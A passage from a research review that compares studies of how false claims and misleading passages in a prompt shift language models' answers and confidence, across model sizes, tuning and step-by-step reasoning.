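LLaMA-13B had an accuracy of about 41% with ten right examples, and ten wrong examples barely changed it. With 32 wrong answers that the model could recognise, accuracy fell by about 17 points, while those it couldn't recognise had almost no effect. A model that seems too small to be vulnerable may therefore lose accuracy when given more wrong examples. LLaMA-7B remained stable throughout.

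A likely explanation is that a model has to know the correct answers to detect that the listed ones are wrong. Once it detects the errors, predicting another wrong answer is a sensible way to continue the text. The result is good evidence that stronger knowledge can increase the damage from a prompt, but it concerns a pattern of errors and doesn't show that a single false sentence about Paris would do more harm to a model that knows Paris well.

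### Larger models that follow false claims less

Experiments with single false claims mostly suggest that larger models lose less confidence. Fouilhé and colleagues interpreted earlier results from Yu and colleagues as suggesting that larger models rely more on memory, and tested this idea on 31 models. Across all the models, size correlated positively and significantly with how often a model gave the original answer after a false sentence, but the results varied greatly between model families.

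In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) studied contextual entrainment in two families of base models, Cerebras-GPT (111 million to 13 billion parameters) and Pythia (410 million to 12 billion). They found that the largest models were four times more resistant to false claims than the smallest, but twice as prone to copying arbitrary tokens. Both changes followed a power law, so each doubling of size multiplied the effect by about the same factor. If the fourfold difference spans the whole Cerebras-GPT range, each doubling reduced entrainment to false claims by about 18%.

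A random word in the prompt and a false claim could therefore affect large models in opposite ways. If an experiment uses unrelated text as a control and a larger model copies more from it, subtracting the control's effect makes the contradiction look less harmful than it would in a small model.

Liu and Chu's comparison of 20 models from the Llama-2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma-3 families was less favourable to large models. Larger models were generally less inclined to repeat a sentence from the prompt. In Qwen3, putting a sentence in the prompt raised its mean log-probability by 3.91 at 0.6 billion parameters and by 3.35 at 32 billion. For false sentences about facts, however, the increase grew slightly with model size.

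Liu and Chu also report that "distraction" increases with size. A higher value means that the added sentence made a different reply more probable, averaged over the whole reply. Neither trend shows whether "Japan" lost more probability in larger models after the false sentence about Tokyo. Liu and Chu's result may also differ from Kukreja and colleagues' because the latter measured how far models favour individual tokens from the prompt, rather than whole replies.

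### Nineteen ways to make the same false claim

*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Kümpel and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of how model size matters when the contradictory statements are direct false claims. The researchers expressed 3,462 false claims in 19 ways, including plain statements, commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France."), hearsay, sarcasm and appeals to authority. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models with 1 to 30 billion parameters.

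After each claim, the model answered two yes-or-no questions, such as whether Paris is the capital of France and whether London is. It counted as following the claim only if it rejected Paris and accepted London, and as keeping its knowledge only if it did the reverse. The context-following rate is the number of times the model followed the claim divided by the number of times it did either. Du, Kümpel and colleagues included only facts for which the model had answered both questions correctly without the claim, and dropped two of the 18 models because they did so for fewer than 10% of the facts.

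In Llama 3 and Gemma 3, larger models generally followed the false claims less often. The tuned Gemma model with 1 billion parameters followed almost all of them. The tuned Qwen3 models followed them often at every size, except for claims that differed in their stated source, so larger size didn't consistently help in Qwen3.

The selection of facts could bias this comparison in either direction. A small model probably knows mainly the most familiar facts. These should be the hardest to override, which would make the observed trend stronger evidence for an effect of size. But a model guessing at random would answer both questions correctly for a quarter of the facts, so a small model's "known" facts may include many lucky guesses that a false claim could easily reverse. Requiring a minimum probability for the original answers would have excluded most of these guesses.

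The context-following rate also leaves out some signs of lost confidence. If a model answers yes to both Paris and London, or no to both, its answers count neither as following the claim nor as keeping its knowledge. Like any count of answers, the rate doesn't measure losses of confidence that leave the answer unchanged. A larger model could lose more log-odds than a smaller one and still have a lower context-following rate.

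In several families, wording also affected larger models' responses more. Averaged over all models, commands, formal language, appeals to authority and sentences addressed to a child were especially persuasive, while claims such as "My brother believes the capital of France is London" and "The capital of France might be London" were especially unpersuasive. It is sensible to give a hesitant claim less weight than a confident one. However, addressing a claim to a child gives no extra reason to believe it, so greater sensitivity to wording isn't necessarily better judgement.

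### Stronger models and wrong memories

In *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) compared how models treat their correct and incorrect answers. They first recorded each model's own answers to questions from the Natural Questions and TriviaQA datasets. Then they showed the model three passages contradicting its answer. The passages gave false evidence if the answer was correct and true evidence if it was incorrect. The table gives the memorization ratio in percent, and higher numbers mean the model kept its own answer more often.

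| Model | Right answers, Natural Questions | Wrong answers, Natural Questions | Right answers, TriviaQA | Wrong answers, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5, 3B | 7.2 | 1.3 | 16.1 | 8.8 |
| FLAN-T5, 11B | 9.8 | 2.8 | 17.9 | 8.5 |
| FLAN-UL2, 20B | 7.1 | 4.8 | 15.9 | 19.7 |
| Baichuan2, 7B | 10.3 | 10.2 | 16.0 | 15.9 |
| Baichuan2, 13B | 15.9 | 12.8 | 21.3 | 18.9 |
| Llama-2, 7B | 13.1 | 12.9 | 19.1 | 17.4 |
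| Llama-2, 13B | 8.5 | 17.5 | 16.2 | 18.4 |
| ChatGPT | 18.1 | 50.7 | 19.6 | 39.4 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that models become more confident in their memory as they grow larger and more capable. The table only partly supports this for right answers. The larger FLAN-T5 and Baichuan2 models kept more of their right answers than the smaller ones, but the larger Llama-2 model kept fewer on both question sets. On TriviaQA, all eight models kept between 16% and 21% of their right answers, although they range from a 3-billion-parameter model to ChatGPT.

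The pattern is clearer for wrong answers, mainly because ChatGPT kept so many of them. Jin and colleagues compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate it. The scoring may exaggerate this pattern. On Natural Questions, only 25.8% of ChatGPT's original answers matched the reference exactly, but on average they contained 59.8% of the reference's words. If answers were marked wrong for not matching exactly, many of them may have been correct but worded differently, and keeping those would have been correct too.

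Another test, on Natural Questions, used prompts containing truthful and irrelevant passages, with or without misleading ones. Adding misleading passages lowered the ratio for right answers by 17.4 points in the smaller FLAN-T5 and 17.7 in the larger one. The drops were 19.9 and 21.0 points for Llama-2, and 16.1 and 25.6 for Baichuan2. The larger model lost more in all three families, which fits the hypothesis, but only the Baichuan2 difference is large. As a share of the starting ratio, the smaller FLAN-T5 lost slightly more than the larger one, 27.6% against 27.1%.

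Jin and colleagues also measured the log-likelihood of the models' answers. In FLAN-T5, it rose whenever the passages contradicted the original answer. In Llama-2, it rose clearly only when true passages corrected a wrong answer. Like the confidence measured on the health questions, this log-likelihood is for the model's final answer, not its original one.

### Separating size from knowledge, tuning and task

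How well a model knows a fact explains these results better than its size does, but the effect depends on the task. When a statement directly contradicts a fact, a model that knows the fact well is usually more likely to keep its original answer. *Investigating Context-Faithfulness in Large Language Models* (2024) sorted questions into four groups by the strength of each model's memory. In every model tested, stronger memory was associated with giving the original answer more often and the contradictory one less often. Memory strength also increased with model size, so larger models may resist contradiction simply because they know more facts well. ClashEval found a similar but modest effect.

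When the prompt contained a series of false examples, firmer knowledge had the opposite effect, because it let the model recognise the pattern. Reversed labels and "if" sentences also test whether a model can work out what it is being asked to do, and larger models are often better at that. Most of the early evidence for the hypothesis comes from such tasks. The main exception is the result of Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, but the larger models' sets in that study probably included more obscure facts.

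Contradiction may hardly matter when the task is clear. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) tested how well open-weight models of various sizes turn structured data into sentences when some of the data is true and some deliberately false. The main judge, Kimi K3, rated the sentences based on false data only 0.05 points lower than those based on true data, on a scale from 1 to 5. With another judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, the difference was three to four times larger, but still small. A model can therefore put false data into words accurately without giving up what it knows.

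Instruction tuning changes the results independently of size. The tuned versions of PaLM never fell below chance with reversed labels, although the base versions did. Tuned models also lost less accuracy than base models after seeing Yuan and colleagues' wrong examples, and they usually followed false claims less often in tests by Du, Kümpel and colleagues. Qwen3-8B was an exception in those tests, with its tuned version following 18.1 percentage points more of the claims than its base version. Tuned Qwen3 models were also exceptions in Fouilhé and colleagues' tests.

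The effect of tuning probably depends on its content. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) trained models on tasks whose labels were arbitrary symbols, so that they had to learn each label's meaning from the examples. At every size, these models followed reversed labels much better than ordinary instruction-tuned models did, even though they had not been trained on reversed labels. Comparing a small base model with a large tuned one is therefore weak evidence about the effect of size. The same problem affects comparisons between ChatGPT and smaller open models, because they differ in training as well as size.

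Larger models also aren't reliably more faithful to a prompt they are supposed to follow, according to both the 2023 paper on KAFT, a training method for improving the use of context, and the 2025 paper on FaithEval, the question set with openly absurd claims.

### The newest models

The tests described so far of the strongest 2026 models count answers and don't measure how much probability the true answer loses. Developers generally don't publish these models' sizes, so the models can only be compared by capability. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* also counted answers, testing GPT-4o and GPT-5 on two-way questions. Accuracy ranged from 90% to 100% when the premises agreed with what the models had learned, so the near-chance results under conflict don't reflect a general inability to do the task. But accuracy on these questions can't show whether GPT-5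 lost more confidence in the underlying facts than GPT-4o.

In Jeripity Venkata's results, which model looks easier to mislead depends heavily on the instruction. GPT-5.5 repeated a lone false sentence about a popular subject more often than Llama 4 Maverick did, but gave the false answer far less often when both were told to answer from their own knowledge. GPT-5.5 may be better at following the instructions a prompt seems to imply, which would affect its answers even if both models lost the same amount of confidence in the fact.

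## Whether step-by-step reasoning makes the drop larger or smaller

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, and an ordinary model does something similar when prompted to think step by step. Either way, the model can compare the sentence about London with what it learned in training, which could make its confidence in "Paris" drop less or more.

### Two opposite predictions

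One argument is that better reasoners lose more confidence because they are more likely to detect the contradiction. Nothing in the prompt shows whether the contradictory sentence or the model's memory is wrong, so the model ends up unsure of both "Paris" and the city named in the sentence. A weak reasoner misses the contradiction and stays confident in "Paris". The opposing argument is that better reasoners, having detected the contradiction, can also judge which claim is more plausible. For a fact as well documented as the capital of France, they should then reject the sentence and lose almost no confidence.

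The first argument depends on a model keeping its original answer when it misses the contradiction. This is doubtful, because in the earlier results the smallest Pythia model copied the false capital whether or not the sentence contained "not". Suppose a model that misses the contradiction gives "Paris" 0.20 and "London" 0.75. If reasoning changed this to 0.48 each, the model would be uncertain about both answers, as in the first argument, but the probability of "Paris" would have dropped less than without reasoning.

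Reasoning also makes the drop harder to measure. Let $x$ be the prompt, $r$ a chain of thought and $a$ an answer. The probability of the answer is an average over all the chains the model might write:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid r, x)$$

Suppose half of the chains of reasoning end at Paris and half at London, and the model then gives that city a probability of 0.99. In any single run, the entropy of the answer is about 0.06 nats, which looks like near certainty. Averaged over all runs, each city has a probability of 0.50 and the entropy is 0.69 nats. To detect this uncertainty, researchers would have to sample many chains with and without the false sentence. The studies below don't do this for known facts, so they test separate steps of the two arguments rather than the drop itself.

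### Whether models notice the contradiction

Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026), in *When Facts Change*, looked for signs of conflict in the chains of thought of open-weight reasoning models. They took Wikidata facts that can't change, such as a person's birthplace, and others that changed in 2025, such as an athlete's team. For each fact, another model wrote a true and a false paragraph of three or four sentences. They prompted the reasoning models to "critically evaluate" the paragraph and decide whether to answer from it or from memory. The table shows results for the unchanging facts, in percent.

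| Model | Correct, no paragraph | Correct, false paragraph | False answer, false paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 33.9 | 5.0 | 94.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 38.2 | 8.1 | 91.3 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 42.8 | 11.4 | 87.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 35.0 | 13.5 | 76.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 57.0 | 33.6 | 57.8 |

Even when the models reasoned step by step, with a prompt that invited them to distrust the paragraph, the smaller ones lost most of their correct answers and GPT-OSS-120B lost about two fifths. The percentages cover all the questions, so the last column includes false answers to questions the models couldn't answer anyway.

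Wallat and colleagues then used a language model to check 1,000 reasoning chains each from Qwen-3-8B and GPT-OSS-120B for any acknowledgment of a conflict. All the chains were written after false paragraphs about unchanging facts, and in half of the cases, the model that wrote the chain had answered correctly without a paragraph. Qwen's chains acknowledged a conflict 16.8% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B's 42.3%. Even if all of these acknowledgments were on questions the model had answered correctly, they would cover only about a third of the contradictions to Qwen's correct knowledge and about 85% of those to GPT-OSS-120B's.

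This is weak evidence for the first step that both arguments share, because the comparison has only one model of each size and the models come from different developers. A model may also detect a conflict without writing about it.

Wallat and colleagues conclude that small models rarely detect the conflict, while larger ones detect it but fail to act on their judgement of whether the fact can change. A birthplace can't change, so a paragraph that contradicts a remembered birthplace is probably wrong. GPT-OSS-120B considered whether the fact could change in 79.0% of its reasoning chains but used this to settle the conflict in only 3.5%. It can also reject a false birthplace simply because it remembers the right one. It gave the correct answer 33.6% of the time on the full set of unchanging facts, so when it resisted the paragraph, it must usually have done so for other reasons.

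Telling the models to think about whether the fact could change made almost no difference to these results. GPT-OSS-120B went from 33.6% to 33.9% correct, and Qwen stayed at 11.4%. But the instruction hardly changed their reasoning either, since only 2.9% of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning chains and 1.5% of Qwen's then took into account whether the fact could change. The instruction had more effect on facts that had changed, where the paragraph was true. It raised the share of GPT-OSS-120B's chains that took this into account from 20.0% to 60.6%, and its correct answers from 63.7% to 74.5%. The paper's abstract says that such prompting doesn't improve accuracy, which fits the results for unchanging facts better than those for changed ones.

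The link Luo and colleagues found between mentioning a conflict and keeping the original answer somewhat supports the rival argument. But a model that knows a fact well may be more likely to do both, so the link doesn't show that mentioning the conflict helped.

If noticing a contradiction lowered a model's confidence in both answers, the models that notice more contradictions should more often give neither answer. By subtraction from Wallat and colleagues' results, Qwen gave neither the true nor the false answer in 1.4% of responses and GPT-OSS-120B in 8.6%, assuming that no response counted as both. This 7.2-point difference is in the predicted direction, but GPT-OSS-120B's lead over Qwen in correct answers was about three times as large, at 22.2 points. Phi-4-mini also gave neither answer in 10.1% of responses, despite being a small model.

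### Whether noticing leads to doubt

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, asked eight models to reason about a contradiction and then rate their own confidence. He used 200 questions about single facts, 100 on subjects with many Wikipedia page views and 100 on obscure ones. Each question appeared under three conditions:

- **Conflict:** The prompt shows the answer that the model gave in an earlier study. The user then reports a source with a different, false answer and asks again.
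- **Document only:** The model must answer from the false document.
- **Own knowledge:** The model must answer from what it knows, and the prompt warns that the document may contain errors.

In every condition, each model wrote out its reasoning, rated its confidence from 1 to 5, and then gave its final answer. Jeripity Venkata classified each answer as the false one, the correct one or neither. Because the models didn't rate their confidence before they saw the document, the study can't be used to measure how much confidence they lost.

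Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were tested with their built-in thinking on and off. Even with it off, they had to reason step by step in the reply, so the comparison shows only the effect of extra reasoning. The table shows two possible signs of doubt on the obscure questions under the conflict condition, as percentages of responses.

| Model | Neither answer | False answer, with confidence of 1 or 2 |
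|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 51 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking on | 50 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, thinking on | 48 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, thinking off | 46 | 18 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 43 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 40 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 31 | 6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22 | 47 |

Much of what looks like doubt in the first column may have other causes. Gemini often invented a third answer, such as "Venice" for a birthplace, and some responses were counted here because the software couldn't read them. A model that kept a wrong original answer would also count here, because that answer is neither the correct one nor the document's. This probably happened often, since the models in his earlier study got many questions wrong even without added text, and these questions are among the most obscure.

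The models were least confident when they adopted the document's false answer. On the obscure questions, the average confidence rating was 4.42 for correct answers, 3.70 for "neither" and 2.98 for the false answer. The order was the same for well-known subjects, at 4.84, 4.42 and 4.02. These ratings don't fit the idea that "neither" mainly means doubt about both answers, because "neither" should then have the lowest ratings. The models seem to have deferred to the document without being convinced by it, which neither argument predicts.

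Jeripity Venkata also correlated the models' confidence ratings with whether they chose the false or the correct answer, leaving out "neither". A negative correlation means that models chose the false answer more often when they were less confident. The correlation was between −0.16 and −0.23 for six of the eight models and close to zero for Claude, with thinking on or off. These figures combine all three conditions, but confidence means something different in the document-only condition, where a model can be sure what the document says even if it knows the document is wrong. With that condition excluded, the correlation on the obscure questions was −0.73 for GPT-4o and −0.59 for Claude.

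He attributes Claude's near-zero overall figure to the own-knowledge condition, where Claude often followed the document with high confidence. That can't be the main reason for the obscure questions, because the −0.59 already includes their own-knowledge responses. The responses that offset it are more likely the document-only ones or those about well-known subjects.

Low confidence was therefore associated with adopting the false answer, but the study can't establish which caused the other. A model may adopt the false answer because it had low confidence in the fact from the start, or the document may have lowered its confidence. Extra thinking made little difference. With it on, Claude gave neither the correct nor the false answer 2 percentage points more often, and Gemini did so 1 point less often.

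Reasoning can also produce support for the false statement. When the document placed The Hague in Douglas County, Llama 4 Maverick wrote that it had found a village of that name in Nebraska, but no such village exists. An automatic search flagged 15.2% of Llama's false answers as claiming such independent knowledge, compared with 3.6% to 6.2% for the other models. About 40% of the flags were mistaken, so the true rates are lower. When reasoning produces this kind of support, the model has a reason to believe the false answer, so it doesn't come to doubt both answers.

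### Uncertainty while the model is reasoning

A more direct measure is the entropy of each token as the model writes its chain of thought. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, measured this on a task that involves no stored facts. They gave models solved arithmetic problems in which a question mark replaced the operator, such as "8 ? 6 = 14", and asked them to solve another. In the conflicting version, one example used a different operator, as in "7 ? 2 = 5".

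In Qwen3-4B, the average token entropy during reasoning rose 22%, from a very low 0.0952 nats with consistent examples to 0.1161 with one conflicting example. In a choice between two tokens, this would be equivalent to the likelier token's probability falling from about 98.1% to 97.5%. The average covers the whole chain, in which most tokens are easy to predict. The rise could come from a few points where the model could treat the conflicting example in different ways, or simply from the less predictable wording of a passage that discusses it.

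When the conflicting example turned a right final answer into a wrong one, 81% of Qwen3-4B's wrong answers followed the operator from that example, even though the other examples outnumbered it by at least three to one. The model was therefore usually switching to that operator rather than making random errors.

Jiao and colleagues also asked models to name the operator, and used the logit lens to read the probabilities at different layers. In one set of results, the correct operator had a probability of 0.532 in the latest layer with consistent examples and 0.393 with one conflicting example. The wrong operator rose from 0.000 to 0.221, which is more than the correct one lost, so the total probability of all other answers fell. This resembles the split between "Paris" and "London" more than a spread to other answers. But the model can only infer what the question mark means from the examples,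 so the result concerns a conflict between examples and may not carry over to a well-known fact.

### Whether noticing leads to rejection

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide the best support for the rival argument in *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*. They compared nine general models with three reasoning models: o3-mini and the thinking versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each question came with two kinds of evidence, ordinary text and a list of short database entries, or triples, such as "Richard Nixon, place of death, New York City". One of the two contained false information, and the prompt warned that they might conflict.

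Either source alone was enough to answer some questions, but the model had to combine them for others. The table shows the percentage of questions that the models answered exactly right when the sources conflicted. The first two columns are averages of the paper's results for single models.

| Source with the error | Nine general models | Three reasoning models | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking |
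|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triples, either source enough | 26.0 | 34.6 | 30.3 | 33.2 |
| Text, either source enough | 46.4 | 47.1 | 53.4 | 40.2 |
| Triples, both sources needed | 24.2 | 36.5 | 26.7 | 37.0 |
| Text, both sources needed | 40.3 | 44.1 | 51.9 | 39.3 |

The reasoning models did better on average in all four cases, though only barely in the second. Several small or old models, such as Qwen3-8B and GPT-3.5, lower the general models' average. In the DeepSeek pair, which is a fairer comparison, thinking helped when the triples were wrong but hurt by about 13 points when the text was wrong. Thinking seems to have made the model rely more on the text, whether or not it was true.

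Prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning had a similar effect. They improved results for 11 of the 12 models when the triples were wrong. When the text was wrong, they helped the stronger models but misled weaker ones such as Qwen3-8B. Zhao and colleagues found that models often justified trusting the text by citing its detail. In one example, a triple correctly gave New York City as the place where Nixon died, while a passage gave Los Angeles. GPT-4o named both cities when asked directly, but named only Los Angeles, the wrong answer, when asked to reason step by step.

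The researchers also tried to stop models from favouring one source too early. Their method has the model list every candidate answer with an explanation, then choose between them in a second step. Laying out both sides this way didn't reliably help the models tell which was true. On questions that either source alone could answer, the method raised the share of exactly right answers in five of six models when the triples were wrong. When the text was wrong, it lowered the share in all six, including from 52.6% to 38.8% for o3-mini.

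DeepSeek's scores may also show doubt. Besides exact matches, Zhao and colleagues report an F1 score, which gives partial credit for a list that contains right and wrong answers. Naming both New York City and Los Angeles would score 67 on F1 and zero on exact match, so a large gap between the two scores suggests that a model often lists both. Without a conflict, the average gap was 6.0 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 6.7 for its thinking version. With a conflict, it was 11.5 and 19.9. Thinking may therefore have made this model more likely to give both answers. Reasoning doesn't have this effect in general, though, because the gap under conflict was only 11 to 12 points for the other two reasoning models and 19.9 for GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model.

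None of these figures isolates the effect of a false statement on a model's memory. The prompt contains both sources, so a model can find the true answer there without having known it. The warning also helped the models notice the contradiction, so the figures mainly measure how models choose between the two sources.

### When the model has to accept the false premise

Some tasks require a model to reason from a false statement as if it were true. A model that answers from what it knows instead will get the answer wrong, so lower accuracy on these tasks is not evidence that the model has lost confidence in the fact, and may even show that it is still confident.

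*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* used prompts of this kind. In one, the model had to assume that excessive rain causes deserts to expand, then say whether excessive rain promotes the growth of cacti. To answer, the model has to accept the false premise and combine it with the fact that cacti grow in deserts. GPT-4o with instructions to think step by step and GPT-5 in its thinking mode were among the models reported earlier as scoring near chance on such questions.

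GPT-5 did much better when the added premise was irrelevant. When told that fatty food causes heart attacks and asked whether excessive rain leads to flooding, it was almost always right, so it could ignore a statement that had no bearing on the question. The rival argument depends partly on this ability, but ignoring an irrelevant statement is easier than rejecting one that directly contradicts the answer.

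In *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025) tested whether 11 models, including o3-mini and a distilled version of DeepSeek R1, could judge if a conclusion follows from its premises. They used five existing datasets and built a sixth, CounterLogic, with 1,800 problems. They prompted the models to reason step by step, consider only the logic and ignore whether the premises were true. Average accuracy across the six datasets was 72% when the conclusion agreed with what the models knew and 58% when it contradicted that knowledge.

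On CounterLogic, the gap between the two didn't grow with the number of reasoning steps, so long chains don't seem to be the problem. The gap was small for simple rules such as "if A then B; A; therefore B", but more than 30 points for two rules that involve negation, one of which is "A or B; not A; therefore B".

A further test on syllogisms replaced the nouns with random strings such as "nsjf". The models were most accurate on believable problems, less accurate on nonsense ones and least accurate on those that contradicted their knowledge. This suggests that prior knowledge improves accuracy when it agrees with the conclusion and reduces accuracy when the two conflict.

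Joishy and colleagues also tried to make the model notice the conflict first. They asked in one turn whether the conclusion was factually correct, and in the next whether it followed from the premises. The 14-point gap shrank to 7 points, and overall accuracy rose by 4 points. Asking both questions in a single prompt brought no improvement.

An analysis of the chains of thought suggests why. Without the first question, the sentences that most influenced the outcome tended to recall facts or deal with uncertainty, whereas with it they were mostly about planning and working through the problem. The first argument is therefore right that models dwell on uncertainty when premises contradict their knowledge, but in this task explicitly judging the conflict reduced the uncertainty instead of causing it.

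The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Only two of the six datasets came with labels showing which conclusions contradict common knowledge. For the others, the researchers used the models' own judgements, which left one of the existing datasets with about 15 contradictory cases for every one that agreed. The task also specifies which source the model should use, whereas a bare sentence about London does not.

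### Whether stated confidence means more after reasoning

Jeripity Venkata tested whether a chain of thought records how the model weighed the evidence. He compared the reasoning of models that gave opposite answers to the same question under the conflict and own-knowledge conditions, after removing phrases such as "the document says". The 71 pairs with opposite answers scored 0.78 on a measure of similarity in meaning, almost as high as the 0.82 for pairs with the same answer. Unrelated responses scored 0.14.

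One question concerned Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese amateur astronomer whom the false document called a politician. Claude accepted the claim under one condition and rejected it under the other. Both times, it recited almost the same facts, including the same comet and guitar teaching, and rated its confidence at 4. The two conditions had different instructions, which may have changed the answer.

GPT-4o was the only model whose written reasoning clearly changed with its answer. In Gemini, the hidden thinking differed more between opposite answers than the reply did, so the visible reasoning may leave out some of the hesitation. Claude's hidden thinking showed no such difference, though only seven pairs were available. The reasoning very rarely contradicted the answer. Jeripity Venkata confirmed one case among 2,263 false answers, in which the reasoning had concluded that the document was wrong.

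Confidence ratings partly reflect what a model knows, but extra thinking didn't make them more informative. The correlation between a rating and whether the model had known the answer beforehand was 0.39 for Claude with thinking off and 0.40 with it on. For Gemini, it was 0.13 and 0.10. Gemini also chose the top rating in 91% of its responses, so its ratings leave little room to detect the effect of a false statement. For obscure questions, the correlation across models was only 0.13. The ratings from GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama depended more on how famous the subject was than on whether the model knew the fact.

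These are correlations, so they don't show whether answers rated 4 are right more often than the model's rating implies. Nakkiran and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning broke the calibration of sampled answers, which is a reason for caution. The models also rated their answers after reasoning, so a rating may reflect how convincing the reasoning was. Each rating covers only one chain, so a model whose chains are divided between "Paris" and "London" could still rate its answer 5 every time.
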